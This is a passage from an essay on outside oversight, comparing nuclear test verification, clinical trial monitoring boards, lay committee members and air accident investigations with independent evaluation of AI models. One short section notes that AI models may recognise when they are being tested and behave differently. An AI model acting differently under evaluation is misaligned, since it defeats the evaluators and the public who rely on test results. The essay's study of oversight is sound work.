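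The agency repeated the exercise on May 5, 1955, as Operation Cue. About 500 people attended, and reporters could walk around the site a day later, according to Popular Science's *Operation Cue, A.K.A. Nuking Houses for Emergency Preparedness*. Nebraska Studies' *Witnessing an Atomic Blast* has a photograph of one civilian, Melba Scott, at the site with the agency's head, Val Peterson. The agency also made a film in which a reporter, Joan Collin, describes her impressions of the test. The visitors could inspect the damaged houses for themselves and learn something useful about which kinds of building were strongest. But the agency chose what they would look at, and it chose blast damage, which a household could do something about.

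Fallout was harder to show. Fehner and Gosling acknowledge that radioactivity from the Nevada tests came down outside the site. In March 1954, fallout from a much larger test at Bikini reached inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. Worldwide protests followed over the decade, and Fehner and Gosling credit fallout and an increasingly wary public together with ending open-air tests.

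A reporter on News Nob could not have seen fallout drifting towards a town without an instrument, or a monitor like Bradley who was willing to share the readings. Without those readings, being there could give a reporter false confidence, as the sight of ships still afloat did at Bikini. A lay witness who sees an AI model refuse a dangerous request could make the same mistake, unless the company also shows them how often the model complied in all the other runs.

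## How American and Soviet scientists watched each other's nuclear tests

Between 1986 and 1989, American and Soviet scientists observed each other's nuclear weapons sites while the American government was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty. The scientists brought their own instruments, unlike the reporters at Operation Crossroads. Their hosts limited what the instruments could record, and the two sides gradually worked out ways to confirm a fact without revealing related secrets.

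### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The argument was over whether a country could secretly test a bomb underground despite a ban. Seismometers, which record ground movement, can detect underground explosions, but American seismologists had never been able to work near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended his country's tests. President Reagan declined to suspend American tests.

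In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up stations near both countries' main test sites. Thomas Cochran, the physicist who negotiated the agreement, described its first year in a talk, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987). The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. By the end of August, three stations were running about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site, and American seismologists from two universities worked there in turns, two at a time, with Soviet colleagues. One scientist told the Los Angeles Times, in *UC San Diego Seismologists*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science but that the work could still be valuable.

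At first the stations had no Soviet explosions to measure. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its government insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military official flew to each station a few days beforehand to see the instruments switched off and sealed, and returned the day after the test. Getting the Americans back to restart the instruments took so long that the stations were shut down about half the time.

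Cochran thought this did little harm, because the project was meant to show that seismometers could detect a secret test. The shutdowns even gave the NRDC advance notice of tests, which the Soviet Union had never given before. Between shutdowns, the stations recorded earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. They also measured the background noise, which determines how small an explosion a station can detect.

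These recordings were also relevant to the American accusation of "likely" Soviet violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, which the two countries had signed in 1974 but not ratified, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion looks bigger from a distance than an American one of the same size. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give an example from Alaska, where the rock also absorbs less than in Nevada. The formula used for Nevada gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion there. They say American officials corrected for only about half of the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites before making the accusation. Cochran reported that early data from Kazakhstan were consistent with Soviet compliance.

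The American government also set limits. It allowed the Soviet seismologists seven days in the country. They could visit their proposed stations only if they first went to the Nevada test site to watch an explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method that Reagan favoured. The Soviet government refused, so the two teams met in a California seaside town and chose the sites from slides, maps and rock samples. Cochran accused the administration of using the visitors for propaganda. He was not neutral, but the episode shows that a host can use an invitation to watch a test to promote its own side of an argument.

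### Whether the stations changed any minds

On August 8, 1986, Representative Edward Markey held up the first recording from Kazakhstan in the House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, credit the stations with reviving congressional support for a test ban. They helped organise the project, so they may overrate it.

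The administration did not change its mind. According to van der Vink and Paine, it complained that seismologists had "no hard data" from the Soviet Union while rejecting a plan for 12 government-run stations there. Paine worked for the NRDC, but it is hard to see how anyone could have answered the complaint without the stations. The United States kept testing until Congress imposed a moratorium in 1992. Better evidence could persuade people who doubted that a ban could be enforced, but not officials who wanted to keep testing.

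Laypeople joined some of the later visits. In 1987 three congressmen and some reporters watched the scientists set off chemical explosions near the Soviet test site to show how sensitive the stations were. A few days later the visitors toured a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, and this one did not. The congressmen could check that with a map and a compass. Three years later the Soviet government began to tear the radar down.

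### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure explosions at each other's test sites. The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, and the Soviets preferred seismometers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the agreement in effect allowed both methods. The comparison below draws on van der Vink and Paine.

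| | CORRTEX | Seismic measurement |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How quickly the shock wave crushes a cable about ten metres from the bomb | The size of the waves that reach seismometers, often far away |
| What the host has to provide | A hole near the bomb, and details of the rock and the layout | Nothing for distant stations, though data on past tests improve the accuracy |
| Main source of error | A mistake of one metre in the distance can shift the result by about 50 kilotons | Differences in how well rock carries the waves |
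| Can it catch a secret test? | No, because someone has to install the cable first | Yes, if the explosion is large enough |

American officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and seismic measurement only to within a factor of 2. For a 150-kiloton explosion, a factor of 2 means that 95% of readings would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But the factor of 2 assumed that analysts used only one type of wave. If they combine Z independent measurements, each accurate to within a factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three measurements with a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. Van der Vink and Paine cite a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

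The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, with Soviet scientists present, and the second at the Soviet site in September. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the treaty limit. The Soviet seismic estimate was 140 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Americans' own device had registered a violation. But the excess was within CORRTEX's margin of error, so the readings did not establish one. A reporter in the control room could have copied the numbers correctly and still misled readers by leaving out the margin of error.

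The governments told each other much more than they told the public. The Soviet Union gave the Americans the yields of five past tests and of its own explosion in the experiment, but the American government would not publish them. Cochran testified that a Soviet minister had told him the Soviet side was willing to release the data. The former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed to release it. A lawsuit to obtain the figures failed.

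The visits built trust among the people who took part. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The public could not get to know the scientists in this way and had little other basis for trust.

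### Rules for suspicious guests

On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX. The two governments later agreed on a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974). The protocol let each side use either method on the other's tests above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with leading to ratification in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine, however, think the argument over CORRTEX was largely a way to delay a complete ban, and they quote a magazine report that White House officials had privately admitted this.

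The protocol reduced the risk that visitors' equipment would record more than the host had agreed to show, a risk AI companies also face. The visitors had to bring two identical sets of their main measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one for them to use and could take up to 30 days to inspect the other. A visitor who had hidden a spying device in one set would have had an even chance of handing it over for inspection. The chosen set stayed under both sides' seals until the visitors received it, so the host could not easily tamper with it.

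The visitors' cables ran close to the bomb and might have picked up signals that revealed its design. The protocol therefore required a device on each cable that cut off any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied the devices, using types that both sides had approved, and both sides could test them. Before the explosion, each side could handle the devices only while the other watched.

A layperson could have observed much of this, including the choice between the two sets and the condition of the seals, but only an engineer could have judged whether the equipment inside worked as claimed.

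### A warhead on the Black Sea

On July 5, 1989, the Soviet government let five American physicists place a radiation detector above a nuclear warhead on the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The NRDC had arranged the experiment with the Soviet Academy to find out whether inspectors could detect nuclear weapons on ships. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) notes that neither government had knowingly let outsiders so close to one of its warheads with such a precise instrument before.

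*The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) lists the onlookers, who included three American congressmen, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and a good number of KGB officers. Cochran had learned the evening before that his team could record for only ten minutes. A KGB officer watched them to enforce the limit, but they added some "setup and calibration" before the official period began and collected about 24 minutes of data.

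The detector picked up gamma rays at energies characteristic of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which are used in nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists in helicopters detected neutrons from the same warhead from up to 76 metres away, while two other Soviet detectors failed to find it. The journalists could see where the detector was and how long it stayed there, but they had to take the scientists' word for what the readings meant. They had more reason than usual to trust the scientists, because the Americans and Soviets had opposing loyalties and still agreed that they had found the warhead. The scientists also agreed that shielding could have hidden it.

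Fetter and colleagues wrote that the readings gave away no sensitive design information, but according to Cochran, Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the readings with a library of American designs to find the best fit, and Cochran was told that they had worked out the general type of warhead. He thought this harmless. However, his team had asked whether someone could deduce the design from scratch, whereas Livermore had existing designs to compare. An AI company deciding what a witness may publish would likewise have to consider what its best-informed rival could learn from it.

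Cochran believes that policymakers ignore reports but pay attention to a demonstration attended by the press and dignitaries. This demonstration seems to have had a limited effect on its main audience. In December 1989 Colin Powell, America's top military officer, wrote to him that nobody had found an effective way to verify limits on such weapons. Two years later both countries removed them from surface ships anyway, without a formal treaty or joint inspections.

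### Managed access and the information barrier

If inspectors can learn too much from a detector's readings, one solution is to let them use the detector without seeing the readings. The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this in the 2000s, in case a country ever had to prove that it was dismantling its warheads. The British had to protect their warhead designs. Norway has promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so its inspectors were not supposed to learn how to build one, even by accident.

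*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) uses the term managed access for the planning and procedures by which a host lets inspectors into a sensitive place. Combined with an information barrier, a device that hides a measurement and shows only a conclusion, an inspection could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on what the inspectors need to confirm and which rooms they have to enter.
2. The host covers or removes anything else that is secret.
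3. Escorts take the inspectors to a sealed container that is supposed to hold a warhead.
4. A detector measures the container, and a processor in a closed box compares the readings with criteria that both sides have agreed, such as the presence of a certain kind of plutonium.
5. The box shows yes or no, for example with a green or red light, and nobody sees the readings.
6. The inspectors put their own seals on the container so that they can recognise it at the next stage of dismantlement.

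The UK and Norway practised verifying the dismantlement of an imaginary warhead. According to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, the teams negotiated the terms and toured the facilities in December 2008, and the inspectors returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantlement. VERTIC, a private verification group, joined the governments in reporting on the first exercise (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009, *Presentation on the UK-Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification*). An outside organisation could therefore take part without endangering secrets, though VERTIC was a specialist group and the exercise involved no real warhead.

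Both sides have to trust the box. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green no matter what is in the container, and the host worries that the inspectors have rigged it to store or transmit the readings. Whichever side last had the box to itself could have tampered with it.

The British and Norwegians developed their barrier together, so both knew how it was meant to work, but that does not prove that a particular box matches the design. The two sides can test the box on objects whose contents they already know. They can also build several copies and pick at random which to use and which to take apart, much as the Threshold Test Ban protocol provided for CORRTEX equipment. The British Pugwash Group (2012), an association of scientists concerned with disarmament, lists tamper resistance as a need separate from the barrier itself.

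Even an information barrier that nobody has tampered with checks only for what its designers chose. A green light for plutonium does not prove that the container holds a complete warhead, since a lump of plutonium might pass the same test. The Norwegian research foundation NORSAR (2012) therefore describes the barrier as one of several tools for tracking a weapon from one stage to the next.

### Secure rooms and yes-or-no answers for AI

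AI researchers have proposed similar arrangements for outside evaluators. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that evaluators need to examine the inside of a model as well as its answers. Companies are reluctant to allow this because anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model themselves.

One remedy that Tlaie and Farrell discuss is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that lets someone run a program on data they cannot read or copy. An evaluator could send in a test and receive the results while the weights stayed inside. Another is to have evaluators work on the company's premises under strict rules, which is close to managed access. They called this the preferred format but said it was not yet feasible. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators in, but with the limits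 on access and publication described earlier.

They also group their technical safeguards to match the two worries about the box. Some protect privacy by keeping a test's inputs and outputs from revealing too much, and others verify that the inputs and outputs are genuine. With both kinds, a company could have a program run an agreed test on a secret model and publish only whether the score exceeded a threshold. METR's statements about whether a redaction mattered serve a similar purpose, but nobody can inspect METR's judgement piece by piece.

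The plutonium in a warhead emits gamma rays at known energies, and physicists from rival countries can agree on what they mean. A dangerous AI model has no comparable signature. Anthropic's weapons thresholds don't include a formula, so a box that gives yes-or-no answers could not apply them. It would be better suited to narrower questions, such as whether the company ran every test it had listed.

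Models also behave differently in different settings, as Tlaie and Farrell point out, and may recognise that someone is testing them. A warhead gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is there. A company can also copy a model, alter the copy and release that instead, whereas inspectors can put a seal on a container and find it again a month later. Evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the file they tested, but it would no longer match after even a harmless update.

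Bargaining power is another difference. The American and Soviet governments each had something the other wanted to inspect, and each could withdraw its cooperation if the other cheated. An AI company gets no such access in return for admitting a witness. If the company switched off the equivalent of the Kazakh seismometers before important events, the witness could do little except tell the public, and only if the terms of the visit allowed it.

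## Independent monitors and lay members in clinical trials

The information barrier in the warhead exercises gives inspectors an answer but hides the readings behind it. Many clinical trials do almost the opposite by letting a data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outsiders, see detailed results that the company running the trial cannot see. The board's members are nearly always experts, but laypeople serve on several other committees that oversee medical research, and researchers have studied what they do there.

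### What a monitoring board does

In a typical vaccine trial, volunteers are assigned at random to get either the vaccine or a placebo, a dummy injection. Neither the volunteers nor their doctors know who got which. According to CNN (2020), even the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, does not know while the trial is running. The board does, so it can notice if vaccinated volunteers are falling ill more often than those who got the placebo. It can then recommend that the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, pause or stop it.

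In June 2020, the US government appointed a single monitoring board for all the COVID-19 vaccine trials it was funding, including those of Moderna, Janssen and AstraZeneca. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, describes how the board worked. They were members and staff of the board, so their account may be too favorable. The 11 members were experts in fields such as vaccines, statistics and bioethics. The government offered them $200 a meeting, and none had financial ties to a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

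A scheduled meeting usually lasted two or three hours and went through five stages.

| Stage | Who attends | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Executive session | Board members and their secretary, a government statistician | Members discuss problems they noticed in the written reports |
| Open session | The same people, with the company, the funding agencies and trial staff | The company presents overall progress, such as recruitment and missing data, without comparing the two groups |
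| Closed session | Board members, the secretary and a team of outside statisticians | The statisticians show the results for the vaccine and placebo groups separately |
| Second executive session | Board members and the secretary | Members agree on their recommendations |
| Report | The same people, with an oversight group of one person from the company and one from each of two government agencies | The oversight group hears the recommendations |

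The open session is not open to the public. The statisticians in the closed session work under a contract with the company, although they are otherwise independent of it, so the board has to trust them to pass on everything that matters.

The board formally only advises the oversight group, although CNN reported that one word from it could stop a trial. Companies seem to follow its advice. When the board asked them to set recruitment goals for different parts of the population, they did, and they temporarily stopped enrolling people from well-represented groups. A company that ignored its board would also leave evidence. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that draft FDA guidance from 2024 advises boards to keep minutes of every meeting, and that the agency can ask for copies after the trial.

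A monitoring board that sees all of a trial's data can still miss a rare danger. Janssen's vaccine trial paused after one volunteer who had received the vaccine developed a rare blood clot in the brain. The board investigated and supported a restart, and no further cases appeared among the volunteers. After the vaccine went into general use, doctors reported more cases, and the authorities recommended a pause that lasted ten days. The side effect was too rare for a trial of tens of thousands of people to reveal clearly.

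### Why interim results stay secret

If people learned halfway through a trial that a vaccine looked promising, volunteers might drop out to get it elsewhere, and doctors might feel uneasy about giving anyone the placebo. The trial might then never produce a reliable answer. A sponsor who could see interim comparisons of the vaccine and placebo groups might be tempted to redefine success or to end the trial when the results looked favorable. FDA's *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors*, an early draft of its advice on monitoring boards, has a section on the risks of letting sponsors see such comparisons.

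Repeated checking also produces false successes. If researchers test a useless drug once at the common 5% significance threshold, they have a one-in-20 chance of concluding that it works. If they test it at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Researchers therefore specify in advance how many cases of illness will trigger an interim analysis, and require stronger evidence to stop a trial early. Some of the COVID-19 trials had planned to check efficacy continuously after only a small number of cases. The board accepted that this was statistically valid but recommended one or two analyses at fixed points, partly because the public would find them easier to understand and trust.

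The board keeps the results secret until it thinks the evidence is strong enough to act on. After first reviewing Moderna's efficacy results, the board recommended showing them to the company and the government agencies because so few vaccinated volunteers had caught the disease. Until the results are shared, volunteers depend on the board to speak up, since nobody else can compare how the two groups are doing.

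### AstraZeneca's 79%

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine it had developed with Oxford University was 79% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) reported 141 cases among 32,449 volunteers.

An efficacy of 79% means that the vaccinated volunteers fell ill at a rate 79% lower than the placebo group. Two people received the vaccine for every one who received the placebo, so if the vaccine had no effect, about 94 of the 141 cases would have been in the vaccine group. The announced efficacy implies roughly 42. With so few cases, ten more among the vaccinated would have cut the efficacy to about 74%, so how the trial's staff classified doubtful cases mattered a good deal.

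The board had been arguing with AstraZeneca about this for weeks. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a reprint of a *Washington Post* report, gives the figures the board had seen. The last row of the table comes from the company's revised announcement.

| Data | Efficacy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 17 | 79% | The board thought the figure "unstable" because many possible cases still needed review, but AstraZeneca announced it |
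| Up to March 16 | 75% | The board advised giving these data to AstraZeneca and urged it to review 33 doubtful cases |
| Up to March 16, after review of the doubtful cases | Possibly 69% | The board warned that efficacy could fall this far |
| Full primary analysis, with 190 cases | 76% | AstraZeneca announced this figure on March 25 |

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, repeated the company's result on the day of the first announcement. NIH's *Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19* (2021) put efficacy at 78.9% and said the independent board had found no safety concerns. A reader could easily have assumed the board had endorsed the efficacy figure too. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, said publicly that day that "numbers don't lie". His institute had a representative in the oversight group that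 received the board's recommendations, so somebody at the institute may already have known about the board's doubts.

Late that night, the board sent AstraZeneca and the government agencies a two-page letter complaining that the company had used "outdated and potentially misleading" data and had chosen the figure most favourable to the vaccine over the most recent and complete one. Early the next morning, Fauci's institute made the objection public. Its statement, quoted in American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine*, was milder than the letter, saying that AstraZeneca "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data". Most people learned of the harsher wording only because the *Washington Post* obtained the letter.

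Two days later, AstraZeneca announced the revised figure of 76%. American Pharmaceutical Review's *AstraZeneca Releases US Phase III Primary Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccine* reported that the analysis included 49 more cases than the first one and that the board had now seen the results. The University of Oxford (2021) reasonably described the two analyses as consistent. The final estimate, published later, was 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 80%, which includes every figure in the dispute. An unnamed federal official had compared AstraZeneca to a student who boasts of an A on the first quiz after getting a C in the course, which looks unfair in hindsight. But the board had objected to the company's choice of figure, without claiming that the vaccine had failed, and an outsider could not have known that there was a choice.

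### How the objection reached the public

The board could not have spoken publicly about its work, because its members had agreed in writing to keep their discussions and papers confidential. The chair could discuss safety problems with the FDA only after the board's rules were amended, and even then only with the company's permission. Some of the AI evaluators at OpenAI are in a stronger position because they keep editorial control of a public report.

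The public heard about the objection because one of the letter's recipients chose to publish it and somebody leaked the rest. The government was paying for part of the trial and held two of the three seats in the oversight group, so it had the information and a reason to protect its reputation. If a company pays for its own trial, its monitoring board may have no comparable recipient for such a letter. The FDA would probably discover a misleading figure when it reviewed the full data, but that could be months after the figure made headlines.

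It is unclear how much the disclosure achieved. AstraZeneca had already planned to carry out the fuller analysis, so the dispute probably brought the new figure forward by days or weeks. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at Georgetown University, blamed AstraZeneca for the debacle and worried that the public might refuse COVID-19 vaccines. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists, was angry with the board and asked what had happened to efforts to maintain confidence in vaccines. The board had argued that choosing a flattering figure eroded trust. All three were guessing about public opinion. Even if the disclosure did reduce confidence, as Hill implied, the board's duty was to protect the volunteers and the accuracy of the results, and it could not do that if it kept quiet whenever an objection might hurt sales.

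Specialists agreed that such a public dispute was very unusual. David DeMets, a biostatistician who had served on monitoring boards for nearly half a century, said that sponsors rarely present results that contradict their board's interpretation. Stephen Evans, an expert on drug safety in London, said that boards and investigators do sometimes disagree, but usually in private. If so, the public cannot know how many private disagreements were settled in the company's favor. When Joffe and colleagues later described the board's work for an audience that included the general public, they mentioned the dispute only briefly and did not say who had been right.

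### Patients on monitoring boards

The government's COVID-19 board had no lay members. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* describes patient advocates as a common addition to monitoring boards, alongside experts in medicine, ethics and statistics. The protocol for a study of stroke recovery, *Morbidity Prevalence Estimate at 6 Months Following a Stroke*, goes further by reserving committee places for stroke survivors, their relatives or their carers. However, the study follows patients over time without comparing treatments, so a patient on the committee would have no treatment comparison to keep secret.

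Some experts might not welcome a layperson. For *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials*, Hinga, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 board members living in Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK. All were experienced professionals, and 18 had trained in medicine or statistics. Most had joined because a colleague invited them, which made the boards seem closed to outsiders. Only one mentioned any training for the role. Some did not even want ethicists as members, because they thought ethical debate might prolong or derail meetings.

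The same interviews suggest a reason to include non-specialists. Several members valued colleagues from the places where a trial was running, who could explain what was happening around it. One called them "the eyes outside". These colleagues were professionals, but a patient could sometimes do the same job, for example by explaining why volunteers had stopped coming to appointments. The researchers found interviewees partly through their own advisers and through recommendations, and they interviewed no patient representatives, so the study is better evidence of how professionals think than of what happens when a patient joins them.

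Boards also prefer to talk until everyone agrees, and most interviewees thought that votes should be rare. This may produce careful decisions, but it makes dissent uncomfortable. A patient who disagrees with ten specialists would have to hold up the meeting, and nobody outside the board would hear about the disagreement.

### Representatives on American drug committees

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice before it approves a drug. The law requires each committee to include a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives, who speak for people with the disease and their carers. They have a vote, and the FDA publishes transcripts of the meetings, so the public can read their questions.

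Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, attended by 98 patient representatives and 39 consumer representatives. They searched for each person's links to patient groups and then for those groups' donors. In 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies that year. In about 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. Even when they named their group, the public had no official way to learn who funded it.

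These figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a group as free of drug company money if they could not identify its donors. But a tie doesn't prove bias, and Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether representatives with ties voted differently. People with a serious illness often join patient groups, many of which take industry money, so a rule against all ties would exclude some of the people who know the disease best.

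They also did not measure how much influence the representatives had. Each meeting had on average one patient representative and one consumer representative among many more scientists, so their votes could decide only a close result. At least 60% of the committees' votes are not unanimous, which suggests that members feel able to disagree, though it does not show how often the lay members dissent. The FDA also does not have to follow the committees' advice. It has said that a member's main contribution is to the discussion, and a good question could matter more than a vote.

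### Non-scientists on ethics committees

An ethics committee must decide whether a trial treats volunteers fairly before the trial can start. American rules require each committee, known as an institutional review board, to have at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no other connection to the institution. One person can fill both roles.

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 review board meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Boards usually assign a few members to study each proposal closely and lead the discussion. Community members rarely had the main role in these reviews and were hesitant to take it on. When they did review a proposal, they were more likely than other reviewers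 to raise confidentiality.

Community members played a much greater role in discussing proposals assigned to somebody else. In those discussions they concentrated on what the researchers would tell volunteers before asking for their consent, which makes sense because a layperson is well placed to notice a confusing consent form. Lidz and colleagues concluded that these members offered a non-scientific view more than they represented a community. The recordings are better evidence of how much the members said than people's memories, but 17 meetings at large research centres cannot represent every committee. They also don't show whether the committee would have reached a different decision without its community members.

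Survey results differ on whether lay members feel respected. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* reports on a survey of 28 non-scientists on the agency's own ethics committees, 89% of whom replied. Nearly three-quarters saw checking the consent form as their main duty. A later review, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, reports that they felt other members listened to them and that they contributed to decisions, but it also cites studies at academic medical centres in which lay members felt badly prepared and not respected. Sengupta and Lo (2003) studied lay members at such centres in *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* quotes Sengupta's view that the culture would change only if the scientists responded to lay members differently.

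The NIH may run its committees better, or people there may have been more reluctant to criticise their hosts. About 25 replies from one agency are too few to tell which. A member can also feel listened to without changing anyone's mind.

Few researchers seem to have timed how long lay members speak on trial committees, but some have timed speakers on other health boards. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* found that patient input took up 6% of meeting time on a clinic's advisory board, compared with 19% for administrators. *Using ethnographic approaches to document, evaluate, and facilitate virtual community-engaged implementation research* found that community partners spoke for 18% and 30% of the time on two boards about COVID-19 testing and vaccination. These shares depend on how many people from each group attended, and the organisers set up the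 boards partly to hear from the community. Patient speaking time doubled in the clinic board's final meeting, so people may need several meetings before they are comfortable talking.

### A witness for people who cannot read

Medicine also has a role for an observer who makes no decisions. Drug regulators and companies in many countries follow an international guideline on good clinical practice. It calls for an "impartial witness" when a potential volunteer, or the person legally entitled to decide for them, cannot read. The witness must be someone independent of the trial whom the people running it cannot unfairly influence.

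The witness reads the consent form and any other written information given to the volunteer, and stays for the whole discussion. If the volunteer agrees to take part, the witness also signs the form to attest that staff explained the information accurately, that the volunteer appeared to understand it, and that they consented freely.

This is the closest parallel in medicine to a lay witness at an AI evaluation, and an ordinary person is well suited to the task. A consent form is supposed to be in plain language, so anyone who can read it can notice when a doctor skips the page about side effects. It is harder to tell whether the volunteer has understood, and under the guideline the witness confirms only that they appeared to. Pressure can also be invisible, since a patient who fears losing their doctor's goodwill may agree cheerfully.

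The signature stays in the trial's records, where an inspector can later check it. The witness is there to protect one person during one conversation, and nobody expects them to say whether the drug is safe or the trial well designed. The public never hears from the witness. The arrangement depends on finding somebody independent, which may be difficult in a small clinic where everyone who can read either works there or relies on it for treatment.

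### Tokens and insiders

Critics have two nearly opposite complaints about lay members. One is that experts invite them for appearances and then ignore them. Bruce Gordon, who chairs an ethics committee in Nebraska, says in *Nurture input from community members* that community members tend to get "shunted" into jobs such as checking the consent form. *Analysing the landscape for prescription to non-prescription reclassification (switch) in Germany*, an interview study, found a similar attitude on a committee that advises on which medicines people can buy without a prescription. Its members wanted to hear from consumers but thought the scientific discussions would be too difficult for a consumer representative. One non-voting member felt they were "not a real member".

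The recordings by Lidz and colleagues suggest that this complaint is overstated. Community members spoke up most when they had no assigned job. The consent form also matters, since it may be the only explanation a volunteer reads before taking an experimental drug. The complaint is more convincing for a board that spends most of its time on statistics, where a layperson might sit through several meetings unable to contribute.

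The other complaint is that lay members turn into insiders, or were insiders from the start. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the ethics committee of Ochsner, a medical centre in Louisiana, as a community member representing the public. He was a retired professor of medicine who had represented scientists on such committees for 25 years. He had also worked at Ochsner for a time, and he joined after talking to his own doctor, who headed the committee. He could challenge a weak experiment in a way that few laypeople could, but he would be unlikely to notice what confuses somebody who has never seen a consent form.

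It is hard to answer both complaints at once. Training and experience help lay members take part, but also make them think more like the experts. Disclosing financial interests and past jobs would reveal some insiders without removing them. Short terms would bring in new perspectives, though members might have to leave just as they were becoming confident. Adding members would help with both problems, because newcomers could learn from more experienced members and a doubter would be less likely to be alone. It might also improve representation, since *Consumer input into health care* warns that one or two people may not accurately reflect the views of consumers in general.

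The impartial witness largely avoids this dilemma because the job is narrow. Checking whether a doctor read out the whole consent form requires no statistical training, and a person who attends a single conversation has little time to become an insider.

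## Who takes part in air accident investigations and who tells the public

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air accidents, invites the companies that built and flew the aircraft to help find out what went wrong. It keeps reporters, lawyers and victims' relatives out of the investigation. The public gets much of the evidence later, and a company that talks to the press too early can lose some of its privileges.

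The Board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They determine the probable cause of an accident and recommend ways to prevent another. They cannot ground an aircraft, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can.

### The team and the parties

After a major accident, the Board sends a "go-team" of 10 to 30 people (NTSB, 2022) to the site. A senior career employee, the investigator-in-charge, runs the investigation, and specialists lead working groups on subjects such as engines, weather and air traffic control.

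One of the five Board members usually goes too. The slides call this member the "public representative for the investigation". The member briefs the press and meets families and elected officials, but does not lead the investigation. A former member who served for 15 years complained in an article for Informa Markets that reporters often think otherwise. By law, at least three of the five members must have relevant technical or professional expertise, so the one who briefs the press may be a specialist or closer to a well-informed layperson.

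The working groups also include outsiders under what the NTSB calls the party system. A party is an organisation the NTSB brings in for technical knowledge that the investigators need. According to the NTSB, the parties to an air accident investigation generally include the FAA, the airline, the unions, and the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines. Each group writes a factual report and asks its parties to check it for accuracy.

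The parties take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that they can submit proposed findings, which the Board publishes. Anyone can therefore compare the findings a manufacturer proposed with the Board's own.

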